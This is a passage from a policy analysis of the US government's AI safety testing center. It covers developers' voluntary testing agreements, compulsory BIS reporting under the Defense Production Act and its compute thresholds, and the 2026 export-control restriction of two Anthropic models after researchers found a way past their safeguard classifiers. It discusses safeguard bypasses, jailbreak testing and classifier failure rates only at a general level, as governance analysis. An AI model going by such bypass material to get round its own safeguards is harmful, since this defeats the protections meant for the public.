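Signing an agreement can improve a company's reputation. OpenAI offered the center early access in the summer of 2024, while facing criticism over safety and over a 2023 security breach it had not disclosed publicly, according to *OpenAI Open to Federal Safety Testing*. Anthropic had less need to change its image. It had already let UK AISI test the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release, its policy chief Jack Clark said in TechRepublic's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*. Microsoft also announced an agreement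 with UK AISI in May 2026. Its chief responsible AI officer, Natasha Crampton, said testing was essential to building trust in advanced systems, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*. Microsoft has good commercial reasons to want that trust because it sells software to banks and hospitals.

The developers also get free expertise from people who know which weapons information the government considers most dangerous. Companies can't easily hire such people, since much of that knowledge is classified. A government tester can sometimes tell a company that a model's answer is worrying without explaining exactly why.

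Cooperation may also help developers avoid stricter rules. Campus Technology's *NIST's U.S. AI Safety Institute Announces Research Collaboration with Anthropic and OpenAI* (2024) noted that California's legislature was considering a bill on AI development when the first agreements were announced. The May 2026 agreements came one day after reports that the Trump administration was considering compulsory reviews before release. The companies must have started negotiating before those reports, so the reports cannot have caused the agreements. But a developer that already shares its models can argue more convincingly that a law is unnecessary. OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* also supports a stronger center as part of a single national system of safety rules, which could spare the company from following different rules in every state.

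Cooperating with the center does not always protect a developer from action by other parts of the government. The Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March 2026 after the company refused to loosen its models' restrictions on autonomous weapons. Anthropic had been cooperating with the center, and it renegotiated its agreement with the center despite the dispute.

Federal sales may become a stronger incentive. According to NIST, the center has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the government, to support evaluations when agencies choose AI products. If agencies started to require these evaluations, a company that refused them could lose government customers.

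A developer has to weigh all this against the time that testing takes. Suppose a company expects to be six weeks ahead of its closest rival and delays its release by three weeks for testing. It loses half its lead unless the rival also waits three weeks. Each company therefore benefits if its competitors sign too, and every large developer that stays out puts those that cooperate at a greater disadvantage. Giving testers deep access also takes engineers' time. Anthropic kept daily contact with the institutes during important phases, and OpenAI built special configurations for UK AISI.

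Leaks are another worry, because an unprotected model, together with a description of the safeguards and their known weaknesses, would be very useful to a criminal or a foreign intelligence service. Sharing more improves the tests but also increases the damage a careless or dishonest tester could do. A company may also fear that officials will use what they learn to restrict its model, which became more realistic in 2026.

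The Sonnet evaluation shows how openness can bring a developer bad publicity. Anthropic let the institutes test its safeguards and publish the results. *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails*, from the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, then pointed to "significant shortcomings" and alarming questions. Those questions were fair, but NIST had said that jailbreaks also worked on other AI systems and that developers could have protections beyond the ones it tested. Companies that had not opened their safeguards to the institutes avoided a government report about them, so the publicity fell on a developer that had cooperated, whether or not its safeguards were worse than its competitors'.

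A large developer probably gains more than it loses by signing an agreement, since it can still decide later how much to share. It has less reason to give the government a model without safeguards early, with full documentation and enough time to study it. The number of companies with agreements is therefore a poor measure of how well the system works. The length and depth of the government's access matter more, and the government does not publish figures on either.

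### More than 40 evaluations

NIST's figure of more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, about two a month since the first agreements, has a similar problem because NIST has not said what counts as one evaluation. It could be an afternoon of automated questions or two months of work by a team of specialists. Testing one model for both cyber and biological abilities might count once or twice. The figure also includes tests done after a model's release.

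The reports on Sonnet and o1 seem to be the only ones NIST has published about pre-release tests of American models, and both date from 2024. Some secrecy is reasonable, because the center should not describe a flaw before the developer has fixed it or publish a test that would teach people to make a weapon. Companies would also stop sharing unreleased models if the center announced their existence. These reasons explain why the center withholds certain details, but not why it publishes nothing about most of the tests. According to Transformer, in June 2026 the administration stopped the center from publishing its assessments, so the developers are not solely responsible for the missing reports.

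Developers can describe the center's work themselves in a system card, the document many publish with a new model to explain its abilities, tests and safeguards. In the summer of 2026, Transformer found that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's card for its Mythos and Fable models listed several weaknesses that UK AISI had discovered, but none credited to the center.

Transformer suggested that UK AISI had become better at this work. That is plausible, because the institute has more than three times the center's staff and had spent months studying OpenAI's safeguards in 2025. It had the capacity for the long attacks on a single system that tend to uncover unusual flaws. The center may also have spent more of its time measuring what models can do, which produces scores rather than a list of flaws to fix.

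However, the center may have found flaws without being credited. It may have reported them in classified settings, or the companies may not have had permission to mention them. OpenAI credited the center by name in 2025 for finding flaws in ChatGPT Agent, and Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* lists it among the organizations that have tested its models. A system card could state how long the center had a model and which version it tested without revealing any flaw. Readers could then tell whether the center found little or hardly tested the model.

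## Why did compulsory reporting go to a different office?

On January 26, 2024, before the institute had a director, another Commerce Department office, BIS, which handles export controls, sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning very powerful AI models. BIS's authority to require answers came from the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president require companies to provide information about the industries that support the country's defense.

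### How the order divided the work

Both offices were carrying out Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed on October 30, 2023. Section 4.1 gave NIST 270 days to write guidelines for developing AI safely, including procedures for red-teaming, or deliberately attacking a system to find its flaws (Federal Register, 2023). Developers could ignore the guidelines, and the institute would test models only with their consent.

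Section 4.2 gave the Commerce Secretary 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing "dual-use foundation models" or showed an intent to. The order defined these as models with at least tens of billions of parameters that learn from broad data, suit many purposes, and perform very well at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. A model also qualified if someone could easily modify it to do such tasks. Safeguards did not exempt a model, so one that was able to help make a weapon counted even if it refused to help customers do so.

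These companies had to report:

- their current and planned training of such models, and how they protected the training from sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and held the model weights (the numerical parameters, which are all a thief needs to run a copy), and how the company guarded them;
- the results of red-team tests, and what the company had done about the problems it found.

Anyone who acquired or owned a very large computing cluster also had to report its existence, location and total computing power.

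The reports on red-teaming were to follow NIST's guidance once it existed. Until then, companies had to report any tests they had run on four subjects: help with biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, using software to influence real or virtual events, and a model's ability to copy itself. This interim rule covered only tests "that the company has conducted", although *Biden Administration Releases Artificial Intelligence Executive Order* (2023), a summary by the law firm Covington, describes the order as requiring red-teaming. A company therefore had no biology results to report if it had never tested its model on biology, and more bad results to report if it tested more carefully.

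The order did not name BIS. President Obama had delegated the power to collect information under the Defense Production Act to the Commerce Department in 2012, and the department had passed it on to BIS, which uses it to survey industries that matter to defense. BIS therefore had questionnaires, confidentiality rules and experienced staff ready when the 90 days began. The Secretary could probably have given the job to NIST, since she could move most functions between the department's offices. Commerce does not seem to have explained why she didn't. Convenience is enough to explain the choice, and NIST also had good reason not to want the job, since it had just begun asking companies for voluntary access.

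### The thresholds

Before training ends, nobody can be certain what a model will be able to do, so the order based the reporting requirement on computing power. The Commerce Secretary was to set the exact conditions after consulting the State, Defense and Energy departments and the Director of National Intelligence. Until then, the order's own thresholds applied. BIS later proposed some changes, which the Federal Register (2024) published in September.

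| What triggers a report | Biden's order, 2023 | BIS proposal, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Training a general model | More than 10^26 operations | The same |
| Training mainly on biological sequence data | More than 10^23 operations | Left to a separate survey |
| Owning a computing cluster | 10^20 operations per second, network above 100 gigabits per second, one data center | More than 10^20 operations per second, network above 300 gigabits per second, any number of sites |

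An operation is a single addition or multiplication, and 10^26 is a 1 followed by 26 zeros. Engineers estimate the operations needed to train a language model by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of tokens (short pieces of text) in the training data, and then by six. They use six because, for each token, every parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition when the model makes its prediction, and correcting the model afterwards takes about four more operations. BIS also counted a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations.

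Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, from July 2024, has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens. Six times 405 billion times 15.6 trillion is about 3.8 × 10^25, or 38% of the threshold. One of the best open-weight models of its time therefore fell well short. A model with a trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens would need 1.2 × 10^26 operations, and its developer would have to report. (Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count in the estimate.)

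The threshold for biological models was a thousand times lower. These models are usually much smaller than chatbots, so a single threshold would have missed them. Training a model with 40 billion parameters on a trillion units of genetic sequence would take 2.4 × 10^23 operations, which is more than twice the biological limit but small by the standards of language models.

The cluster threshold corresponds to roughly 100,000 Nvidia H100s, the standard training chip in 2024, running at the precision developers commonly used then. If such a cluster did useful work 40% of the time, it would reach 10^26 operations in about a month.

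In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, Omaar (2024) objected to computing thresholds on behalf of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. The objection has some merit, because the amount of computing a developer uses for a model doesn't directly measure how dangerous the model is. Developers also keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing, so a fixed threshold misses more over time. But a company knows how much computing it plans to use before it starts, and BIS could check that figure against the size of the cluster. A threshold based on dangerous abilities would have required agreed tests, which NIST and others were still trying to develop.

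### BIS's proposed rule

A survey covers only one point in time. On September 11, 2024, BIS proposed a permanent system of quarterly reports and asked for comments within a month.

A company would email BIS by the 15th of January, April, July or October if it had started a training run or acquired a cluster above the threshold, or planned to within six months. BIS would reply with questions on the subjects in Biden's order, and the company would have 30 days to answer. It would have 14 days to complete an incomplete answer and seven to clarify an unclear one. A company with nothing new to add after its first report would still have to confirm this every quarter for seven quarters.

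The rule would have covered American citizens and permanent residents, organizations formed under American law, including their foreign branches, and anyone located in the United States. Universities and nonprofits counted as companies. Few organizations could afford a run that large. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and that their reports would take 5,000 hours a year in total. With 15 companies, that would be about 330 hours each, or two months of one employee's time. The wide range is odd, because BIS had surveyed the same industry eight months earlier. BIS may have kept it wide to avoid revealing what companies had told it.

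BIS also noted that the threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use" at the time, so the duty mainly applied to the next generation of models. xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, probably took several times 10^26 operations to train.

The reporting schedule was better suited to monitoring the industry than to stopping a dangerous release. A company planning to start a large training run in June would notify BIS by April 15, might receive questions on May 1, and would answer by May 31, before there was a model to test. If training ended in September and the model went on sale on November 1, the next notice would be due on October 15, and the answers about red-team tests might not arrive until mid-November. BIS could have asked for them sooner, but the rule did not require the company to wait for BIS before releasing the model.

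### Did the Defense Production Act allow this?

The Act has three main parts, which the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes. One lets the president make companies fill government orders first, and another lets him pay for new production. Biden's order relied on section 705, which is in the third part and lets the president demand reports, inspect records and property, and take sworn testimony. He may do so as far as is "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion", to enforce or administer the Act. Section 705 also expressly covers studies of whether American industry can support the national defense. Someone who willfully refuses to comply risks a fine of up to $10,000, which would mean little to an AI company, or up to a year in prison, which might concern the executive who signs its reports.

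BIS defended its rule by connecting each kind of information to defense. It argued that makers of aircraft, tanks, missile launchers, radar and security software already use AI, so the government needs to know which companies are building the best models, whether those models are reliable enough for military equipment, and whether an enemy could steal or sabotage them. BIS said the government also has to prepare for enemies that use such models themselves, so the rule asked about biological weapons and hacking. The Act's definition of national defense helps this argument because it includes homeland security as well as military production.

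Critics thought Biden's use of the Defense Production Act stretched a law about industrial supply to cover AI safety. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group at George Mason University, pointed out that his order grew out of broad worries about "societal harms" such as discrimination and job losses, yet based its reporting duty on a Cold War defense law. Complaints about the Act predate the dispute over AI and continued after it. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that presidents of both parties have used an ever wider idea of national defense to intervene in the economy. He mainly criticizes subsidies, but the same broad idea of national defense let Biden require the reports.

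A president may have several reasons for using a lawful power, so the order's other aims don't settle the question. A better argument for the critics is that the rule went further than an ordinary BIS survey. Those surveys mostly cover employment, suppliers, finances and research. The AI rule would have created a reporting duty with no end date, and covered plans for products that did not yet exist and their possible misuse by criminals. That looked more like supervising an industry than surveying it. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that agencies need clear permission from Congress for decisions of great economic and political importance. In 2024, it told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws.

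BIS could have replied that requiring 5,000 hours of paperwork from at most 15 rich companies is not a decision of great economic importance, and that Congress had explicitly left the need for information to the president's discretion. Its questions about computing clusters and the protection of weights would have been the easiest to defend, because they concern the capacity and security of an industry the military uses. The question about self-replication would have been harder to defend. A court might have upheld part of the rule.

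No court seems to have ruled on the matter. Companies had little reason to sue over reports that were confidential and fairly cheap to prepare, especially when the government was also a customer.

The government could also argue that the Act's power to inspect property lets it test an unreleased model without the company's consent, if a model counts as its developer's property. But spending weeks trying to make a model design a weapon is very different from examining a building or a set of accounts. Biden's order did not attempt this, and testing remained voluntary.

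### The case for two offices

Keeping compulsory reporting out of NIST preserved the argument that companies would trust the agency, because the people who tested a developer's model could not report the company for a missing answer. NIST could also discuss early drafts of its guidance with companies without either side treating every remark as a statement to a regulator. The Future of Life Institute's list of NIST's legal authorities includes no general power to demand companies' records. Giving NIST that power would have changed how companies saw the whole agency, including the laboratories that calibrate their instruments.

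Anthropic and OpenAI signed their agreements with the institute in August 2024, seven months after the mandatory survey, so compulsory reporting elsewhere in the department did not deter them. This supports keeping reporting and testing in separate offices. But the companies would have known that both offices answered to the same Secretary, which suggests that developers can tolerate more compulsion than the trust argument implies.

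This arrangement left the office that could demand information poorly equipped to judge it. BIS has engineers and people who understand export licenses and supply chains, but its surveys had not needed specialists in how language models fail. If a company reported that its model gave novices no significant help with a biological weapon, a NIST evaluator would want to know whether the testers had removed the model's safeguards, how many volunteers took part and how skilled they were. The company could decline to answer NIST. BIS could compel answers, but its staff might not think to ask these questions.

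BIS also saw only what companies wrote about their own tests, while the institute could run a model itself and find something its developer had missed. Comparing a company's report with the institute's results would have been valuable, because any gap would show that the company had either tested badly or left something out.

A single office with both powers could have made that comparison every time. But developers might have helped it less, and in January 2024 neither NIST nor BIS had the staff to do it well. Using two offices was reasonable for the first year, provided they could share what they learned.

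### Could the two offices share information?

The law probably allowed BIS to show the reports to NIST. Section 705 protects confidential information that companies provide, and forbids officials to disclose it unless the president decides that secrecy would harm the national defense. But BIS regularly carries out surveys at the request of the Defense Department, NASA and other agencies, and gives them the analysis. Biden's order also required companies to inform "the Federal Government", not BIS alone. NIST employees who read a report would have had to keep it confidential, as they already did with developers' trade secrets.

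The proposed rule did not set up any procedure for this. It did not say that NIST would help write the questions, read the answers or learn when a company planned a large training run. Notice of training runs would have been especially useful because the institute often had little time with a model before its release. Six months' notice would have let it prepare tests and borrow specialists from other agencies. Officials could have arranged this informally, since they worked in the same department, but neither office seems to have said publicly whether they did.

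The order did let NIST influence BIS's reporting requirements through its guidance on red-teaming. The institute published a draft on managing the misuse of dual-use models in July 2024 and a revised draft in January 2025. If Biden's order had survived, a final version could have determined which test results companies had to report. NIST would then have affected what BIS required without enforcing it, much as its computer security guidelines affect defense contractors.

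Passing a developer's voluntary disclosures from NIST to BIS would have been riskier. If BIS could read everything a company told NIST, the company would have little reason to treat the two offices differently. It would probably have been best for the compulsory reports to go to NIST, and for NIST to keep voluntary disclosures confidential except in an emergency. Neither the order nor the proposed rule limited NIST's sharing in this way.

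### The end of the reporting duty

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). BIS had not issued a final rule by then and does not seem to have issued one since. Georgetown University's database of AI policies, AGORA, lists *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) as neither enacted nor finalized, although the entry relies on a copy from November 2024. The companies' answers to the January 2024 survey remained confidential.

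The compulsory half of Biden's system lasted about a year, while the voluntary half is still running under its third name. This is partly because the reporting duty had attracted far more opposition, and partly because the institute's agreements with companies did not depend on the order. The order was a president's instruction to his own officials, so revoking it did not end those agreements.

Trump's June 2026 order on frontier models covers some of the same tasks, but it relies on developers' voluntary cooperation and does not restore compulsory reporting. The Congressional Research Service warned that this could leave gaps if important developers decline. When Commerce restricted a released model in 2026, it used export controls, a separate BIS power.

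The revocation of Biden's order ended the instruction to survey AI developers, but BIS kept the power to do so, which came from Obama's 2012 delegation. It could send developers another mandatory survey without a new law, as long as the Defense Production Act remains in force. BIS still surveys other industries. In November 2026, it and the Pentagon announced a survey of about 500 manufacturing organizations on obstacles to 3D printing for defense, according to Newsroom America.

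The Act has become a less reliable basis for compulsory reporting. Congress has always given most of it an expiry date, and it let those parts lapse on September 30, 2025, as Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse* (2025) explains. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists four provisions that never expire. Section 705 is not one of them, so for about six weeks the government had no current legal basis for new compulsory surveys of this kind. Congress revived the Act in November until January 30, 2026, and in December extended it to September 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026).

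In early September 2026, Trump signed a temporary spending law that also extended the authorities for defense production, according to The Trucker's *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump* (2026). He used the Defense Production Act again on October 22 to support oil production and refining, according to The Straits Times' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining* (2026). The spending law expires on December 11. By early December, the White House budget office was preparing for another, lasting until March 31, according to Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026).

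In April, the House Financial Services Committee voted 41 to 0 for a longer extension. The bill would keep the Act in force until September 30, 2031, but let the president put government orders first only in declared emergencies. By mid-August, nobody had introduced a matching bill in the Senate, and the House bill will expire when this Congress ends in January unless both chambers pass it. A future president who wanted to require AI reports as Biden did would need the Act to still be in force.

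## What happened when Commerce restricted a released model?

On Friday, June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict two AI models that Anthropic had released three days earlier, and the company withdrew them from all customers worldwide. Commerce dropped the restriction 18 days later. The center had apparently tested the models before the order, and it tested their safeguards again before the restriction ended. The episode therefore gives some evidence of how much the center's tests count when officials with legal power make decisions.

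### The order of June 12

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model. Anthropic sold Fable 5 to the public with classifiers that caught dangerous requests and passed them to an older model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected organizations for defending computer networks. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5's safeguards were the main barrier to public use of that ability, so a serious hole in them could have made it widely available.

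Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way past some of those safeguards. Their report set off a scramble inside the White House, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, wrote on X that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and had reluctantly imposed the controls after he refused. The timeline in eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington* includes a 90-minute ultimatum from the White House. If the timeline is right, Anthropic could comply only by withdrawing the model, because a company could hardly repair a safeguard and test the repair in that time.

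Commerce Secretary Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It barred the company from giving any foreign national access to either model without a license, whether that person was abroad or on Anthropic's own staff in California. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties but didn't explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report that News Times (2026) republished. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans who were using Mythos 5 to protect American networks.

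The two sides disagreed about how serious the bypass was. Sacks described it as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon", and a senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Anthropic replied that the bypass had exposed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #75* gave a more careful version of the government's concern, arguing that if people could easily get around the safeguards, Fable could pose the kind of risk that might lead a government to intervene with any other technology. Testers can measure how easily people get around the safeguards.

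But the bypass may not have been the only reason for the order. Albergotti (2026) reported in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* that officials also suspected a China-linked group of having used Mythos. The claim rests on one person familiar with the matter, and Anthropic said that the government never raised it. If the claim is true, no test of Fable 5's safeguards could have resolved all of the officials' concerns, because one of them was about who had access to Mythos.

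### How the models came back

Two days after the order, 54 security professionals asked the government to lift it and adopt an "open, scientific and transparent process" for assessing AI risks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cyber Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic’s Frontier AI Models*. They argued that the order took a useful tool away from defenders while similar abilities remained available elsewhere, including in Chinese models.

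On June 15, Anthropic's senior technical staff went to the Commerce Department for talks, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The center's director, Chris Fall, also held technical meetings with the company and administration officials.

On June 18, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House, including Obernolte and Lieu, sent Lutnick a letter with 12 questions (Office of Representative Liccardo, 2026). They asked for the technical evaluations behind the order and the names of the offices that had prepared them. They also asked whether Commerce had judged other companies' models by the same standard, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted.

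In a second letter, on June 26, Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners". *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that the letter didn't mention any change for Fable 5. Mythos 5 came back first even though it had fewer safeguards. The government could check a short list of organizations, whereas anyone could buy access to Fable 5, so the public model depended much more on its safeguards. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

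Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the reported bypass. Anthropic said the classifier stopped the technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked more harmless requests from programmers. On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the license requirement for both models, and Fable 5 became generally available again on July 1. Mythos 5 did not return to all its earlier users. Anthropic was still working with the government to extend access to other American and foreign partners, even though it no longer needed a license.

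### Is using a hosted model an export?

BIS normally controls a product by publishing a rule that every exporter can read. It can also send a company an "is informed" letter, which tells that company that certain exports now need a license. BIS has regularly used these letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. They are fast because BIS doesn't have to invite public comment first, and the government keeps them private, so other companies may not learn what a letter requires or why. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) described such letters as familiar but the breadth of this one as unprecedented.

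*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies the letter's two legal grounds. The first is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used that power before. The second is a regulation that lets BIS require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

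The second ground supports a narrower order than the one Lutnick sent. A model that is very good at breaking into computers would interest Russian military intelligence. But the letter would also apply to a Canadian accountant, for example, and it didn't explain how her use of the model would help a foreign spy. The lawyers at Mayer Brown thought the models' reported hacking abilities gave the finding of risk some factual basis, but they knew of no precedent for using such a finding to require a license for every foreigner in the world.

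A harder problem is that export controls apply only if something is exported, reexported or transferred. Anthropic's customers don't receive a copy of the model. When a user in Toronto types a request, the model runs on servers that Anthropic controls, and only the answer comes back. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) found the legal framework "facially plausible" but separated three things the government might be trying to control.

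The model's weights fit most easily into the law, because they are the technology itself. The regulations also treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, called a deemed export. But ordinary users never get the weights, so controlling them would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom might be the people best able to repair the safeguards.

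The government might also be able to control particular answers as "technology," which the regulations define as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. A detailed answer about attack software might qualify, but an ordinary answer, such as a recipe, would not. This argument could justify banning certain outputs, but Commerce restricted the whole model. To justify that, it would have had to show that Anthropic's filters were too weak to separate dangerous answers from harmless ones, which the two sides disputed.

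Commerce's position was weakest on use of the model itself. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had said that using software on someone else's server is not an export if the user doesn't receive the software or its underlying technology. In January 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over such use. Critics took the bill as a sign that BIS didn't already have this power. That inference is reasonable, though legislators sometimes pass a law just to remove doubt.

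Commerce could reply that a Chinese laboratory could copy some of Fable 5's abilities through distillation, without ever seeing the weights. In distillation, a developer sends a model an enormous number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that this is enough, because BIS said in 2016 that merely potential access to technology does not count as a release. The essay also compares distillation with reverse engineering, in which a programmer works back from a finished program to its original code. The regulations exclude finished programs from the rule on deemed exports even though reverse engineering is possible. But this comparison mainly helps foreigners inside the United States, since sending a finished program abroad can still be an export.

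An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority. Commerce withdrew the order a week later, which probably left the court with little to decide. Such cases are difficult anyway, because the 2018 act exempts export-control decisions from most of the ordinary law on challenging agencies in court. Anthropic had objected publicly but obeyed at once. Even an order with an uncertain legal basis can take a product off the market if the company fears prosecution and expects to need the government's goodwill later.

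Commerce could have used a sounder procedure. Mayer Brown suggested that BIS might publish a control in a temporary category for newly controlled items, once it had identified the technical features that made a model dangerous. Every developer would then know the rule. But BIS would need measurements like the center's to write such a rule.

### What the center tested

Anthropic said that before it released the models, the US government, UK AISI and several private organizations had joined its own teams in attacking Fable 5's safeguards, for thousands of hours in total. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had also approved the release. If an official did approve it, another part of the government still reversed that decision within days.

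It is unclear from either account how much of the testing the center did. In the summer of 2026, Transformer reported that the center seemed to have tested the model days before it went offline, and that Fall had reportedly been briefed on the model's abilities. But the center's evaluations seemed to have had little influence on the order. Lutnick signed it after a struggle among people close to the president, including Sacks, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and several business leaders. Transformer, citing Politico, lists the national cyber director and the White House staff secretary among the officials who first discussed the response, but not Fall.

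Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, gave a different impression at a House hearing in July. When Representative Pramila Jayapal asked whether a call from Amazon's chief executive had led to the order, he said it was based on "our evaluation of the risks". She then asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, and he answered that another part of Commerce, which he named as the center, assessed the models, according to S&P Global (2026). He added that BIS had not put the order through an interagency review and did not have to. Kessler linked the center's work to the order, but he did not say that the center had found the model too dangerous or had recommended restricting it.

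Anthropic wrote that the center's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The center has not published its own account. If Anthropic's is accurate, the government's testers thought well even of the safeguards that Commerce had treated as inadequate.

That is possible without anyone having made a mistake. If the safeguards stopped 999 of every 1,000 serious attempts to get past them, a tester who had seen many weaker systems could fairly call the safeguards strong, while an official could decide that even one success in 1,000 was too dangerous to allow. The tester can estimate how often the safeguards fail, but someone else has to decide what failure rate is acceptable. Commerce had not published a limit, so neither Anthropic nor the center could have known in advance whether the model would pass.

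The new classifier's success rate of over 99% raises the same problem. If a safeguard failed 1% of the time and every attempt were independent, a person who tried 100 times would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, the company may notice them, and Anthropic said the few answers that got through might not be detailed enough to help an attacker. Before accepting that rate, an evaluator would therefore want to know what happens when the classifier fails and whether a slightly different attack succeeds more often. Nobody has said publicly whether the center looked at this.

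Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* reported that the center examined the new safeguards before Commerce dropped the controls. Lutnick then wrote that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*. He presented a technical review as part of the reason for withdrawing the order, but had not cited one when he imposed it.

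### Two readings of the episode

Defenders of the center's place in NIST can argue that separating measurement from enforcement worked. BIS had issued the order, so if it had called the new safeguards good, it would have seemed to be excusing its own retreat. Anthropic had an even greater interest in a favorable result. The center had not signed the order and had nothing to sell, so both sides could use its findings. Anthropic also had reason to be angry with Commerce, yet it let the department's testers examine its safeguards while the order was in force. Afterwards it promised government evaluators more early access, help from its technical staff, and computing power for their tests.

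A less favorable reading is that the tests carried little weight until powerful people wanted them. The center had apparently examined the model before June 12, but a report from a private company led to the model's removal. According to Transformer, Bessent and Wiles later pressed Commerce to work with Anthropic to reopen access. A favorable test then gave the administration a technical reason to do what some of its most senior members already wanted.

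The second reading explains the order better. Nothing public shows that anyone waited for the center's judgment before sending the letter, and Anthropic's account suggests that this judgment would not have supported it. The withdrawal is harder to interpret, because under both readings we would expect a good test result to come first. It would be more revealing if the center had found the repair inadequate while the White House wanted the model back, but no such case is publicly known.

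The center might have had more influence if the government had decided beforehand what would justify restricting a model. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) distinguishes two standards. The government could restrict a model only if it materially adds to what an adversary can already do with other tools, or it could restrict any model that has a dangerous ability, even if similar models are available. Anthropic's defense relied on the first standard, since it argued that other models could find the same flaws. There is also a serious argument for the second, because a government that waits for proof that an ability is new may act after the ability has spread.

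The choice affects what the center should measure. To find out what a model adds, evaluators need comparisons like those in the 2024 reports, but they should include Chinese open-weight models, since an American export order cannot recall them. They can test a model alone to find out whether it has a dangerous ability at all. Hoefer thought the center could already assess what models can do, but that the government had no published standard for which results would lead to which restrictions. In an August letter, a group of senators was still asking which agencies and officials evaluated the risks and made the decisions (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026).

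The episode also changed the bargaining over voluntary access. On the day Lutnick partly restored access to Mythos 5, OpenAI said it would first release its new model, GPT-5.6, only to selected partners approved by the government. The administration had requested this without issuing an export order. According to Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, Lutnick wrote in a June 30 letter that Anthropic had agreed to work on protocols for its future models and report malicious activity, and that Commerce might require a license again if the company broke its commitments. Kessler told the House that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary process in Trump's June order on frontier models.

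A developer therefore has a stronger reason to let the government test its models early, since repairing a safeguard before release costs much less than withdrawing the model from every customer three days afterward. But Kessler's testimony weakened the argument that companies will trust NIST because it lacks regulatory power. A company's lawyers can no longer assume that the center's findings won't reach the office that can restrict a product.

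## How does a civilian agency test for classified dangers?

Suppose a tester asks a model how to design the core of a nuclear bomb and needs to know whether the answer is right. A physicist without a security clearance can compare it with textbooks, but textbooks leave out the details a bomb maker would most need. A weapons designer at an Energy Department laboratory knows those details. However, under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, information about nuclear weapon design is secret, whoever produces it, unless the government has declassified it. Writing "correct" beside the answer in an ordinary report could therefore reveal a secret. Even the list of questions may be secret, because it shows which problems the government thinks a bomb maker still has to solve.

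Biology is more open, since scientists publish most of what they learn about pathogens. But government specialists may know from classified work what problems past weapons programs ran into. A model that solves one of those problems is more dangerous than one that repeats a microbiology textbook, but a tester who doesn't know the problems could give both the same score.

To test for classified dangers properly, the center needs secret reference material, people cleared to read it, and secure computers that can run the model. NIST has little of each, so the center relies on other agencies for them.

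### The 2024 memorandum

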